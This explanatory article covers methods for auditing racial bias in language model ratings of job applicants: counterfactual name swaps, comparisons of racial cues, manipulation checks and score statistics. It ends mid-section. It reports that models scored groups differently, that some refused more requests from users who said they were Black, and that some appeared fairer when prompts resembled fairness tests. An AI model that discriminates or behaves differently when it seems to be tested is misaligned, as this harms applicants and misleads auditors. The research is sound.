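# Racial bias in language model ratings of people across occupations, tested by changing only the racial cue in a prompt

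## What is being tested, and where does the method come from?

Tests of racial bias in language model ratings measure whether a model scores the same job applicant differently when only a sign of the applicant's race changes. A researcher takes one description of a person, makes copies that differ only in a name or some other racial cue, has the model rate each copy for a job, and compares the ratings. The copies, together with the instructions around them, are called counterfactual prompts. Social scientists have used the same design on human employers since about 1970. They call it a correspondence experiment because the employer learns about the applicant only from a written application.

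A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of written language from an enormous body of text and writes new text in response to the text it receives, called the prompt. A prompt can be a single question, or an instruction followed by a job advertisement and a full application. If the instruction is to give a number from 1 to 5, the number in the model's reply is the rating. The model produces that number the way it produces any other word. No programmer wrote a rule that awards points for a degree or for ten years in the trade, so researchers can't look up whether race affects the rating. They have to vary the prompt and see whether the rating changes.

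Hiring software was common before language models arrived. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) explains that the older kind learns from past applications that people have already rated, and predicts how those people would have rated a new one. A language model can start from a plain description of the task instead, which is convenient for a firm with thousands of applications to read, nearly all of them text. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, call automated matching "a load-bearing component of high-volume staffing pipelines" in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. It is less clear how many firms use language models in particular. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) cites UK surveys in which 62% of companies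 use AI for hiring, but that figure covers AI of every sort.

Unlike a yes or no, a numerical score also ranks applicants. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, ran 210 résumés through four models with six response formats (what the model must return) and found that numerical scores were generally more sensitive to differences in qualifications than pass-or-fail judgments. This sensitivity is also useful in a bias test, because a racial cue can change a score even when its effect is too small to turn a yes into a no.

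### One test from start to finish

A test might use the base profile from Chupilkin (2026), *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, which describes an applicant for an operations manager's job at a logistics company, with eight years of relevant experience, a team of 15 and a strong-performer rating in each of the past three years. Chupilkin stated the applicant's race outright, but most tests signal it with a name, so the researcher might put Emily Walsh at the top of one copy and Lakisha Washington at the top of the other. Both copies instruct the model to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly the applicant deserves a final interview and to return only the score. The researcher sends them as separate requests, so the model can't compare them, and gets back two scores, such as 94 and 95.

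A one-point difference in a single pair of ratings means very little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The same prompt sent twice can return 94 and then 91. Chupilkin had each of 18 models score every profile ten times, which averages out much of that noise. Repetition doesn't correct for an unusual résumé or name, so the researcher also needs more of both. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, put each of 12 hiring profiles under each of 40 names and had five models rate all 480 applications from 1 to 5.

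*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers 20 entry-level jobs with about 361,000 fictitious résumés. *FAIRE* (2025) covers ten occupations, including HR, teaching and finance. Bone and colleagues covered 76 occupations, but mostly had models choose between two candidates instead of rating one. The racial gap for each job is the average rating under one group's cue minus the average rating of the same profiles under a White cue.

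### The experiments on employers

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) started from a disagreement among economists over why Black Americans were twice as likely as White Americans to be unemployed and, when employed, earned nearly 25% less. Some economists blamed discrimination by employers, and others blamed differences in skill. Survey data could not settle the question because an employer sees far more of an applicant than a survey records, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same job. But training could not make two people identical, and the actors knew what the study was about.

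Bertrand and Mullainathan tested for racial bias in hiring by varying the names on résumés. They took real résumés from job sites, altered them enough to protect their owners, and answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002. The jobs were in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were far more common among Black people than white people, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names that many people did not associate with the expected race. Maurice and Jerome, for example, were distinctively Black in the birth records, but many people did not think of them as Black names. They usually sent four résumés to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one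 résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names, so the White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. A White-sounding name raised the callback rate by the same amount as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not distinguish the size of the gap in one occupation or industry from its size in another.

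Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the same kind of experiment on a far larger scale, with 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest companies in the United States. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black and one distinctively White name. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. Adjusted for the other details the experiment varied, the gap is 2.1 percentage points, about 9% of the Black contact rate. Much of the fall from 50% in the earlier study to 9% in this one comes from the higher overall contact rate. These employers contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants, so a broadly similar gap in percentage points is a much smaller fraction of that rate.

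Some later papers on language models misquote this benchmark, which is an average gap of 2.1 percentage points. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points. That figure appears in Kline and colleagues' tables, but it is the difference between two regression constants and describes only applicants without the other traits that the experiment varied (men under 40 with no associate degree, and so on). Bone and colleagues write that employers were "2.1% less likely" to call Black applicants back, but a gap of 2.1 points is a 9% reduction.

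The gap varied widely across firms, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Industry explained about half of the variation between firms, and gaps were larger in sectors where jobs involve more social interaction. Gaps also differed by job title, but once Kline and colleagues allowed for which firm had posted the job, the remaining differences were indistinguishable from noise. The apparent differences between occupations may therefore have come from the companies hiring for them.

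### Why one changed detail isolates a cause

Gaebler and colleagues show why comparing ratings of real applicants is not enough to test for racial bias. They used a public records request to obtain the applications of 801 people for teaching posts in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a recorded interview. They had GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, rate each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). If the district had advanced only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have advanced more often than White ones. With a threshold of 4, White applicants would have advanced more often, and with a threshold of 3 the gap mostly disappears. These estimates are imprecise, but even precise estimates would not establish bias. Black applicants to this district may have had better or worse applications than White ones,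 so a gap in ratings could reflect a sound reading of the files.

The raw difference between groups of real applicants is a sum:

*difference in average ratings = effect of the racial cue + effect of everything else that differs between the groups*

Only the first term bears on racial bias in the sense tested here. More applicants give a better estimate of the sum and no help in splitting it, unless the researcher can measure everything else that the model reads. A counterfactual prompt sets the second term to zero. Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing names, titles and pronouns. They also removed details that might contradict the new identity, and drew the applicant's college at random from a short list without regard to race. What the applicant had said about running a classroom stayed in every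 version. If the average rating still moves with race, the cue moved it. (The cue is not quite the same thing as race, because a name can suggest social class too.)

Researchers can't send a human employer the same résumé four times under four names, because the employer would grow suspicious. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead sent each employer different résumés and assigned the names at random. Over thousands of applications, differences in résumé quality even out between the name groups. An and colleagues kept this approach when they tested a model, randomly drawing work histories, schooling and skills and then randomly assigning names.

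The groups must be matched in the actual data as well as in the plan, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that one of their own experiments failed to do this. In a side test of two reworded instructions, Black-named applications appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White-named ones on the five-point scale under one of the rewordings, which would have been a large effect. But the schedule for this smaller test had tied certain names to certain applications, and the Black names were assigned to weaker ones. Under the original instruction, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap was −0.01. A new run with the names distributed evenly gave a consistent result.

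### What changes when a model replaces the employer

Random assignment and matched content can be used unchanged to test a model. Gao and colleagues reused almost all of Kline and colleagues' design, giving each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name and asking for a yes-or-no decision on a phone screening. The design's weakness also remains, because it works only if the evaluator detects the cue and interprets it as intended, which is as uncertain for a model as for a busy manager.

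Language models can be tested much faster than employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan needed most of a year to send 4,870 résumés, while Bone and colleagues sent 121,600 requests to each model they tested, and their final run took roughly 24 hours on a single graphics processor. A model that starts each request afresh also keeps no memory of the last one, so a researcher can send the identical résumé under forty names. Kline and colleagues had to space their pairs a day or two apart to avoid detection. But the number of requests can overstate how much evidence a study has. Vohra and Ravikiran made more than 40,000 requests, yet their hiring results rest on 12 base profiles, which they list as a limitation. Writing more profiles by hand is slow, so Yashwant and colleagues have language models write them. This adds a risk that was absent from the older experiments, because a model that rewrites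 a résumé for a new identity may also make the candidate sound slightly better or worse.

Unlike an employer who receives an application in the mail, a model needs an instruction, and the wording of that instruction can affect the results. To test this, Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-4 translate their instruction into a foreign language and back, which turned "teacher" into "educator" and "fit" into "suitability". The racial gaps changed only modestly. An and colleagues replaced a bare job title with a full advertisement from the job site Indeed, and their results held. These checks are reassuring, but each covers only a handful of wordings on a single model, and an employer's own prompt will differ from all of them.

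A test of one model tests only one evaluator, however many requests it includes. Kline and colleagues compared 108 firms and found that some treated Black applicants far worse than others did, so applicants could still apply to firms that treated them better. But Bone and colleagues argue that if many firms adopt the same model, they also adopt the same biases.

Bertrand and Mullainathan called their own outcome measure crude, because a callback is neither a job offer nor a wage. A model's rating is even further removed from an actual job, since no employer has acted on it. An and colleagues had to assume a hiring decision, so they treated every résumé with a score of 80 or more as hired, which was about 35% of them.

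## How is race signalled, and do different signals give the same answer?

Most tests signal race with only one cue. Drawing a conclusion about a racial group from such a test means assuming that another cue would have given the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) checked this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* and found that it is often wrong. With the same model and questions, Black users can appear to do better when one cue is used and worse when another is used.

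### The cues in use

Studies usually signal race with a first name. Roy and colleagues compiled 400 first names, 40 male and 40 female for each of five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. A full name also includes a surname, which is often a stronger clue than the first name for Asian and Hispanic applicants.

A stated label, such as "a Black woman", leaves no doubt about the intended race and changes almost nothing else in the prompt. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an experiment on job advertisements, found that differences between racial groups disappeared when the prompt gave the race as "not specified", so the label had produced them. But few applicants write their race on a résumé, and a model may treat an explicit label as a sign that race is supposed to matter.

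Résumés also contain less obvious cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) used anonymised résumés in Singapore that still listed languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages alone, and they favoured résumés with markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.97 for that inference, where 1 is perfect. FAIRE, the ten-occupation test, signalled race with invented text about racial experience as well as names.

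Two more cues come from research on chatbots. One is dialect, where the researcher rewrites the request in, for example, African American English. The other is earlier conversation, where the prompt begins with messages the user has supposedly exchanged with the model. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conversations written by GPT-4o in which each user message contains one hint, such as a food, a hobby or a cultural reference, but never names a group.

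### How researchers build a name list

Most lists of names start from official records that pair names with race. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, used North Carolina's voter file and accepted a name if 90% of the people who had it belonged to the intended group. Gaebler and colleagues took 100,000 names from the same file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the twenty highest-scoring full names for each combination of race and gender.

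Strict cut-offs are harder to apply to Black names because fewer names are distinctively Black. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) required at least 90% of people with a White, Hispanic or Asian first name to belong to that group, but only 80% for Black first names. They had to lower the cut-off for Black surnames to 45%, so most people with a surname on their Black list may not be Black.

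Records show which racial groups use a name, but an experiment that signals race by name depends on the race readers infer from it. Crabtree and colleagues therefore showed 600 full names to 4,026 people in the United States and collected about 44,000 judgments. On average, people recognised the intended race of 85% of names from their own group and 71% of names from other groups, even though the names had been chosen for being distinctive.

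Lists of names built from different sources can have almost nothing in common. Tonneau and colleagues took the 50 names most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender from each of three sources, and no name appeared on all three lists. The Black male names from a 2023 dataset by Rosenman and colleagues include Jamarcus and Tyquan. Those from a 2018 dataset by Tzioumis include Percy and Roosevelt. The third list, from a survey of how people perceive names, includes Maurice and Jerome, both of which Bertrand and Mullainathan had dropped from their own list.

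### What else a name suggests

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. The characteristic ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. Two researchers who each pick ten Black female names may therefore signal quite different personal and social characteristics.

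Class is the best-documented of these extra signals. Respondents surveyed by Crabtree and colleagues thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with White names. Names also suggest foreignness. Respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen. People were more likely to assume that someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English rather than Asian.

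Perceived class also changes perceived race. Gaddis, in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to see a name as Black if it was one that highly educated Black mothers tend to choose, such as Jalen or Nia. In Barlow and Lahey's *What Race Is Lacey?* (2018), student raters were four times as likely to call a White name Black when they imagined an uneducated mother as when they imagined a highly educated one. A researcher who avoids names that suggest poverty may therefore end up with names that don't signal race.

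*An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) uses results from an audit study to defend such names as a signal of race. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) drew on five surveys and found that the names signal class as well. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of race alone needs to separate the two signals, but an employer checking whether a model marks down applicants called Lakisha does not, because real applicants with that name are affected by both. All of these ratings came from people. A model trained on human writing has probably picked up similar associations, but surveys of people can't establish that.

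### The same questions under four kinds of cue

Tonneau and colleagues gave three models 14.8 million prompts in which a user asks for advice. The models were GPT-5.2, a leading model at the end of 2025 that has since been overtaken, and LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, two small models that anyone can download. In the health prompts, the user describes a symptom and asks whether to seek care. In the legal prompts, the user describes a situation, such as unpaid overtime, and asks whether it is illegal. The model must answer yes or no in both tasks. In the salary prompts, the user gives a job, a city, and their education and experience, and asks what starting salary to request. The right answer does not depend on the user's race in any of the three tasks.

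In the salary task the model advises the user, whereas a model that rates a candidate judges someone on an employer's behalf. The salary task is the closest to a hiring test because it returns a number, but a higher number might mean that the model rates the user's worth more highly or only that it encourages the user to bargain harder. The results are therefore only weak evidence about hiring, though they are strong evidence about racial cues.

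Each prompt appeared once without a cue and then with each kind of cue. Names and labels came in a short note before the question, for example that the user's name is Tyrone or that the user is a Black male. For dialect, a model translated the prompts into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases that made up the prompts and corrected two. The earlier conversations came from two collections of real exchanges between models and Americans whose race was on record. Tonneau and colleagues then calculated how far each cue moved each answer:

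*shift = answer with the cue − answer to the same prompt without it*

If two cues for the same group are interchangeable, they should raise and lower the answers to the same prompts, so the shifts they cause should have a correlation near 1. For Black users, the three name lists correlated with one another at about 0.99, and the two collections of conversations at 0.92. Names and stated labels correlated at 0.84. Earlier conversation correlated with the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect did so at only about 0.49.

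The correlation of 0.99 between two lists of names is weak evidence that they signal race consistently. When Tonneau and colleagues compared Black names with White names, the shifts also correlated at about 0.99. Adding any name changes the answers in much the same way, so two lists would agree closely even if neither conveyed race. Across all cues, the shifts for Black and White users correlated at 0.98 when the cue was the same, but the shifts for a single group correlated at only 0.66 when the kind of cue differed. The form of the cue affected the answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

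The choice of cue matters most for the racial gap itself. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine pairs of task and model, Black users came out ahead with at least one cue and behind with another, and the difference between the two cues was too large to be chance. Single cues disagreed with the conclusion that most cues supported for the same pair in 32.4% of cases.

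With millions of prompts, even very small differences are statistically detectable. GPT-5.2's salary advice, for example, counts as a reversal because the ratio ran from 0.999 under one cue to 1.018 under another. On a $90,000 salary, that ranges from $90 less for Black users to about $1,600 more. The largest gap of any kind was about 8%. The 32.4% includes cases where one cue showed no gap and the majority showed one, so it overstates how often cues gave gaps in opposite directions. The majority isn't necessarily right. Dialect disagreed with it in six of the nine pairs and names seldom did, but three of the seven or eight cues compared were lists of names, so names had a large influence on the majority.

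Different cues give different answers partly because they change more than the user's apparent race. Adding an earlier conversation makes a prompt several times longer and raises its reading level by about five school grades. African American English lowers the reading level by about two thirds of a grade. In all nine pairs, reading level predicted the model's answer even after Tonneau and colleagues accounted for race.

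Weeber and colleagues, who compared six cues on seven models, also found that group differences depend on the cue. They looked at 24 combinations of a task with race, gender or age. A name in the standing instructions that precede a conversation produced a significant difference between groups in one of the 24, while a label in the user's own message did so in 20 of the 24. The answers under different cues were still highly correlated, at 0.91 to 0.96, and above 0.98 for salary questions. But these are correlations between the answers themselves, and a model recommends a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier whatever it is told about the user. Correlating the shifts in the answers removes that common pattern.

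### Does the model notice the cue?

If a name makes no difference to a rating, the model may be even-handed, or it may not have connected the name with a race. A manipulation check is meant to tell these apart. The researcher shows the model the same text again and asks for the person's race instead of a rating. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to answer "Black", "White" or "Unknown", with these results for prompts that contained a Black cue:

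| Cue | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated label | 99.3% | 99.4% | 65.1% |
| First name, Rosenman list | 35.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| First name, Tzioumis list | 11.9% | 4.7% | 0% |
| First name, Elder and Hayes list | 8.6% | 4.7% | 0% |
| African American English | 9.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation (two collections) | 0.2% | 0.1% and 1.7% | 0% |

Gaebler and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their full teaching applications, and in most cases the model's answer matched the intended race more than 90% of the time. At least three differences between the two studies could explain the gap between 90% and 8.6%.

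One difference between the studies is how strongly the prompt signals race. The teaching applications used a first name and surname chosen to indicate race as clearly as possible, and the name could recur through a résumé and an interview transcript. Tonneau and colleagues gave only a first name in a one-line note. Signal strength also mattered within their own results. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" four times as often for the Rosenman names as for the Elder and Hayes names when asked the same question, though it gave that answer only 35.6% of the time even for the Rosenman names.

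The wording of the question probably explains some of the remaining difference. Tonneau and colleagues let the models answer "Unknown", and GPT-5.2 did so by default when a prompt had no cue. They also told the models to settle doubtful cases by choosing what is more plausible in the US population, where White people greatly outnumber Black people. Their instructions told the models to consider phrasing, cultural references and health concerns, but did not mention names. In the teaching study, the models replied in their own words, and Gaebler and colleagues sorted the replies into four races or "refused or unparseable".

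The two studies also tested different models. Gaebler and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024, and the low scores in their study came mainly from weaker models that refused or wrote nonsense, seldom from models naming the wrong race. A newer model might be more reluctant to guess race from a name, although GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" from names more often than LLaMA did on every list. Neither study varied the signal, the question and the model separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference in results. Asking GPT-5.2 the teaching study's question about the single first names would answer much of that question.

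A cue that scores low on the check may still do harm. OLMo2-7B never answered "Black" for African American English, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower for users who wrote in it. The model may have reacted to the grammar without linking it to race, or it may have made a link that a one-word answer can't reveal. In salary advice from GPT-5.2, the race the model inferred had a larger estimated effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. Recommendations were $1,239 higher when the model inferred that the user was Black instead of White, compared with $238 higher when the prompt contained a Black cue. Both estimates come from one analysis, and in a further test in the same paper the larger one was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

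### Stated and implied identity

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) popularised the idea that a model might treat a stated race differently from an implied one. They put 2,019 tweets in African American English and their standard English translations into sentences such as "a person who says … tends to be", without mentioning race. They then measured the probability that models assigned to various adjectives as the next word, and repeated the test with unpaired tweets that also differed in content. The adjectives that models linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in people since the 1930s. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive adjectives.

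Hofmann and colleagues also had the models match speakers with 84 occupations. Speakers of African American English were less likely to be matched with jobs in general, and the jobs most strongly linked to them, such as cook, soldier and guard, mostly needed no degree. Psychologist, professor and economist were among the jobs least linked to them. Other dialects and misspelled text did not produce the same stereotypes strongly enough to explain the result. However, the experiment measured associations between words and did not have the models rate applicants. The newest of the 12 models was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the numbers are out of date.

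Newer work suggests that the contrast persists in later models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models that labelled texts by their supposed authors' traits, including how employable they seemed. Dialect still counted against authors across the models, while judgments based on names may have been overcorrected. The paper's explanation is that a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily is easier to notice when checking a model than a penalty for dialect. That is plausible, but it is a conjecture about how developers correct their models.

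A dialect changes a prompt's wording as well as the implied identity. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) avoided this in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They gave 14 models 100 everyday moral dilemmas and conveyed the gender and race of the people involved either as labels or as the only solution to a logic puzzle. With the hardest puzzles, this information turned decisions against the person 4.4 percentage points more often than with labels, and in the person's favour only 0.9 points more often. The shift remained in the cases where the model had solved the puzzle correctly.

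They conclude that models are fair when a prompt looks like a fairness test and less fair when it doesn't, but the evidence for a racial effect is weaker than that suggests. The 4.4-point figure is an average over every group, including White people, so it doesn't measure a racial gap. Outcomes worsened most for Hispanic people and least for White and Muslim people, which does suggest that the gaps between groups widened somewhat. But working through a hard puzzle first may also change a model's decisions for reasons unrelated to identity, and three models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction.

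Stating an identity doesn't always help the person. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, and almost none from users who wrote in dialect. Weeber and colleagues found that earlier conversations often led to higher results for Black users and lower ones for White users, but stated labels reversed this on two tasks. These results suggest that a label and a hint test different things, and that neither is a purer measure of racial bias.

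### What a name-only test can claim

A well-run name test measures how much replacing one set of names with another changes the average rating, for a particular model, instruction and set of profiles. This is useful in practice because nearly every application has a name on it and hardly any has a racial label. The test supports a broader claim if several lists of names give the same gap and the names have similar ratings for class and citizenship. Unless the names are matched on those ratings, a gap between Lakisha and Emily shows an effect of the names but not necessarily of race, because the names also suggest other things.

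A finding of no gap supports a weaker conclusion. The model may treat the groups alike, or it may not have connected the names with a race, which a manipulation check can help detect. The finding also doesn't extend to other racial cues. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring an application. That system would show no gap in a name test but could still mark down applicants for a language, club or turn of phrase associated with their race.

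## How is a shift in ratings measured?

The racial gap compares the scores that the same base profiles receive under two racial cues. As a formula:

*racial gap for group g = (1/N) × Σ (score of profile i under group g's cue − score of profile i under a White cue)*

N is the number of base profiles, and Σ means adding up the differences across them. A negative gap means the model scored the group lower than White applicants with the same profiles. A researcher who uses several names per group, or sends each request several times, averages those scores within each profile before subtracting.

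Here are six invented applicants, each rated from 1 to 5 without a name, with a White name and with a Black name:

| Profile | No name | White name | Black name | Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.83 | −0.17 |

The racial gap is −0.17 points, and all of it comes from the third profile.

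### Why the original résumé is the wrong yardstick

Some studies compare each edited résumé with the unedited one. In the example, Black names lowered the average rating by 0.50, three times the racial gap. But White names also lowered it, by 0.33, so most of the fall for Black names came from adding any name. Subtracting one difference from the other removes that shared effect: −0.50 − (−0.33) = −0.17.

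Adding a name can itself change a real model's ratings. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) added a line with a name to the top of each of 572 nameless CVs. Laya, a small open model that picks from fixed answers instead of writing text, ranked CVs an average of 2.0 places lower with a Black name than without a name, and 1.5 places lower with a White name. The researchers warn that comparisons with the unmodified CV include the effect of adding a name, and they calculate their score gaps against a reference group instead.

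Almost any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded one sentence, it did so 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate. They then repeated an earlier study of medical triage on two Llama models, comparing each edit with rewordings that changed a similar share of the text. The edits had a larger effect than rewording in only 5 of 120 tests.

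Rerunning the same prompt is not a sufficient baseline either. Yang and colleagues found that the edit had a larger effect than the model's own randomness in 14 of 24 comparisons, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when compared with the effects of rewording. In a test of racial bias, the natural baseline is the effect of replacing one White name with another. Vohra and Ravikiran used a similar baseline in their ranking test, with made-up groups of names that all shared one race and gender.

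The share of answers that change is also a poor measure of bias because it has no direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) puts eight names on each résumé and counts how many pairs of names fall on opposite sides of a threshold:

*flip rate = k(8 − k) / 28*

Here k is the number of versions that pass, and 28 is the number of possible pairs. If four of the eight pass, the rate is 16/28, or 57%, whether those four are all the White names or a random mixture. Models that scored full résumés consistently favoured some groups. When they were given only one evaluative sentence from a résumé summary, these differences disappeared, but decisions flipped more often at mid-range thresholds.

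The difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups has a similar problem, because it can never be negative. With four groups and only normally distributed noise, it averages 1.8 times the typical difference between two groups. *AgentFairBench* (2026) therefore recommends correcting for the number of groups before comparing it with the noise between two groups.

### Standard deviations and pass rates

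A gap of two points means one thing on a 5-point scale and another on a 100-point scale. To compare them, researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread around their average:

*standardised difference = racial gap / standard deviation of the ratings*

This ratio is often called Cohen's d. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The White-named scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.58, so the standardised difference is −0.17 / 0.58, or about −0.29. Dividing by the standard deviation of the Black-named scores would give −0.45, and using the pooled standard deviation would give −0.34. The result also depends on the choice of profiles. Six nearly identical applicants would have a small spread in scores, so the same gap in points would give a much larger standardised difference.

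An employer cares more about who passes. At a threshold of 4, five of the six applicants pass under either name. At a threshold of 5, one White-named applicant passes and no Black-named applicant does. The same average gap can therefore leave pass rates equal at one threshold and leave one group with no passes at another. A small gap can also have a large effect. If a model gives half the applicants in each group exactly 70 and the employer's threshold is 70, lowering one group's ratings by one point would cause half of its members to be rejected.

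### Ties, round numbers and ceilings

Five of the six pairs in the example are ties. A tie on a 5-point scale may mean that the name had no effect, or that its effect was too small to move the score by a whole point.

Models use some numbers much more often than others, which limits how much a finer scale helps. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), models rated political texts from 1 to 9, and one Llama model gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8. On scales from 0 to 100, models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) used a deliberately unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, and 58.5% of GPT-5-mini's scores were exactly 7.0. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 law exam essays either 3.5 or 7.5, although its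 written comments were coherent. The numbers that models use most also depend on the scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models placed between 44% and 67% of texts in the political centre, depending on the scale, while human raters placed 19% there.

One remedy uses the probabilities behind the printed score. Before it writes a number, a model assigns a probability to each possible one, and the researcher can average the numbers with those probabilities as weights:

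*weighted score = Σ (number × probability of that number)*

Suppose the model gives a score of 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40% under one name, and 70% and 30% under another. The most likely score is 4 both times, but averaging the scores weighted by their probabilities gives 4.4 and 4.3. Licht and colleagues found that this weighting made the scores more accurate. It helps little when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as larger models tend to do. Some companies don't release the probabilities, but sending the same request many times and averaging the answers approximates the weighted score.

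The ends of a scale can hide gaps too. If an applicant already gets the top score of 5 under a White name, a Black name can only match or lower it, so the test can't detect an advantage for the Black name. Likewise, it can't detect a penalty if the profile is so weak that it already gets the lowest score. A test therefore needs profiles whose scores can move in either direction.

### Randomness and temperature

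Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. At 0, the model should always choose the most probable word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared essay scores at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 and attributed 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to the higher setting, depending on the model.

A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models screened research papers five times at that setting, and many gave different answers from one round to the next. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists rounding inside the computer and unannounced model updates among the reasons. It suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is within about 0.2 points of the average on a 5-point scale. Some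 models don't let the researcher lower the temperature at all.

Ul Haq and colleagues scored each of their 572 unchanged CVs seven times. GPT-6 Luna's scores for the same CV had a standard deviation of 4.1 points out of 100, so the difference between two single scores would have a standard deviation of about 5.8. If this noise is independent across CVs, the average difference over all 572 has a standard deviation of about 0.24 points, which is small enough for a study to measure an average gap of less than one point.

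Individual applicants don't benefit from that averaging. In a typical rerun, 29.6% of the CVs that usually made GPT-6 Luna's top five dropped out, partly because of ties at the cut-off. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name signalling ethnicity, between 34.5% and 43.6% dropped out, and the highest figure was for White names. Without the reruns, nearly all of this turnover would have seemed to be an effect of the names.

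Repeating a prompt only reduces the effect of random variation in the ratings. If a model consistently rates a group lower, more runs will measure that penalty more precisely but won't remove it.

### Separating a gap from chance

In the six-pair example, the standard error of the gap is 0.17. The standard error is how much an estimate would typically vary if the researcher drew new profiles. Here it is as large as the gap, so the example provides no real evidence of bias.

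Larger studies usually estimate the gap with a regression, which splits every score into parts:

*score = overall average + group effect + profile effect + name effect + noise*

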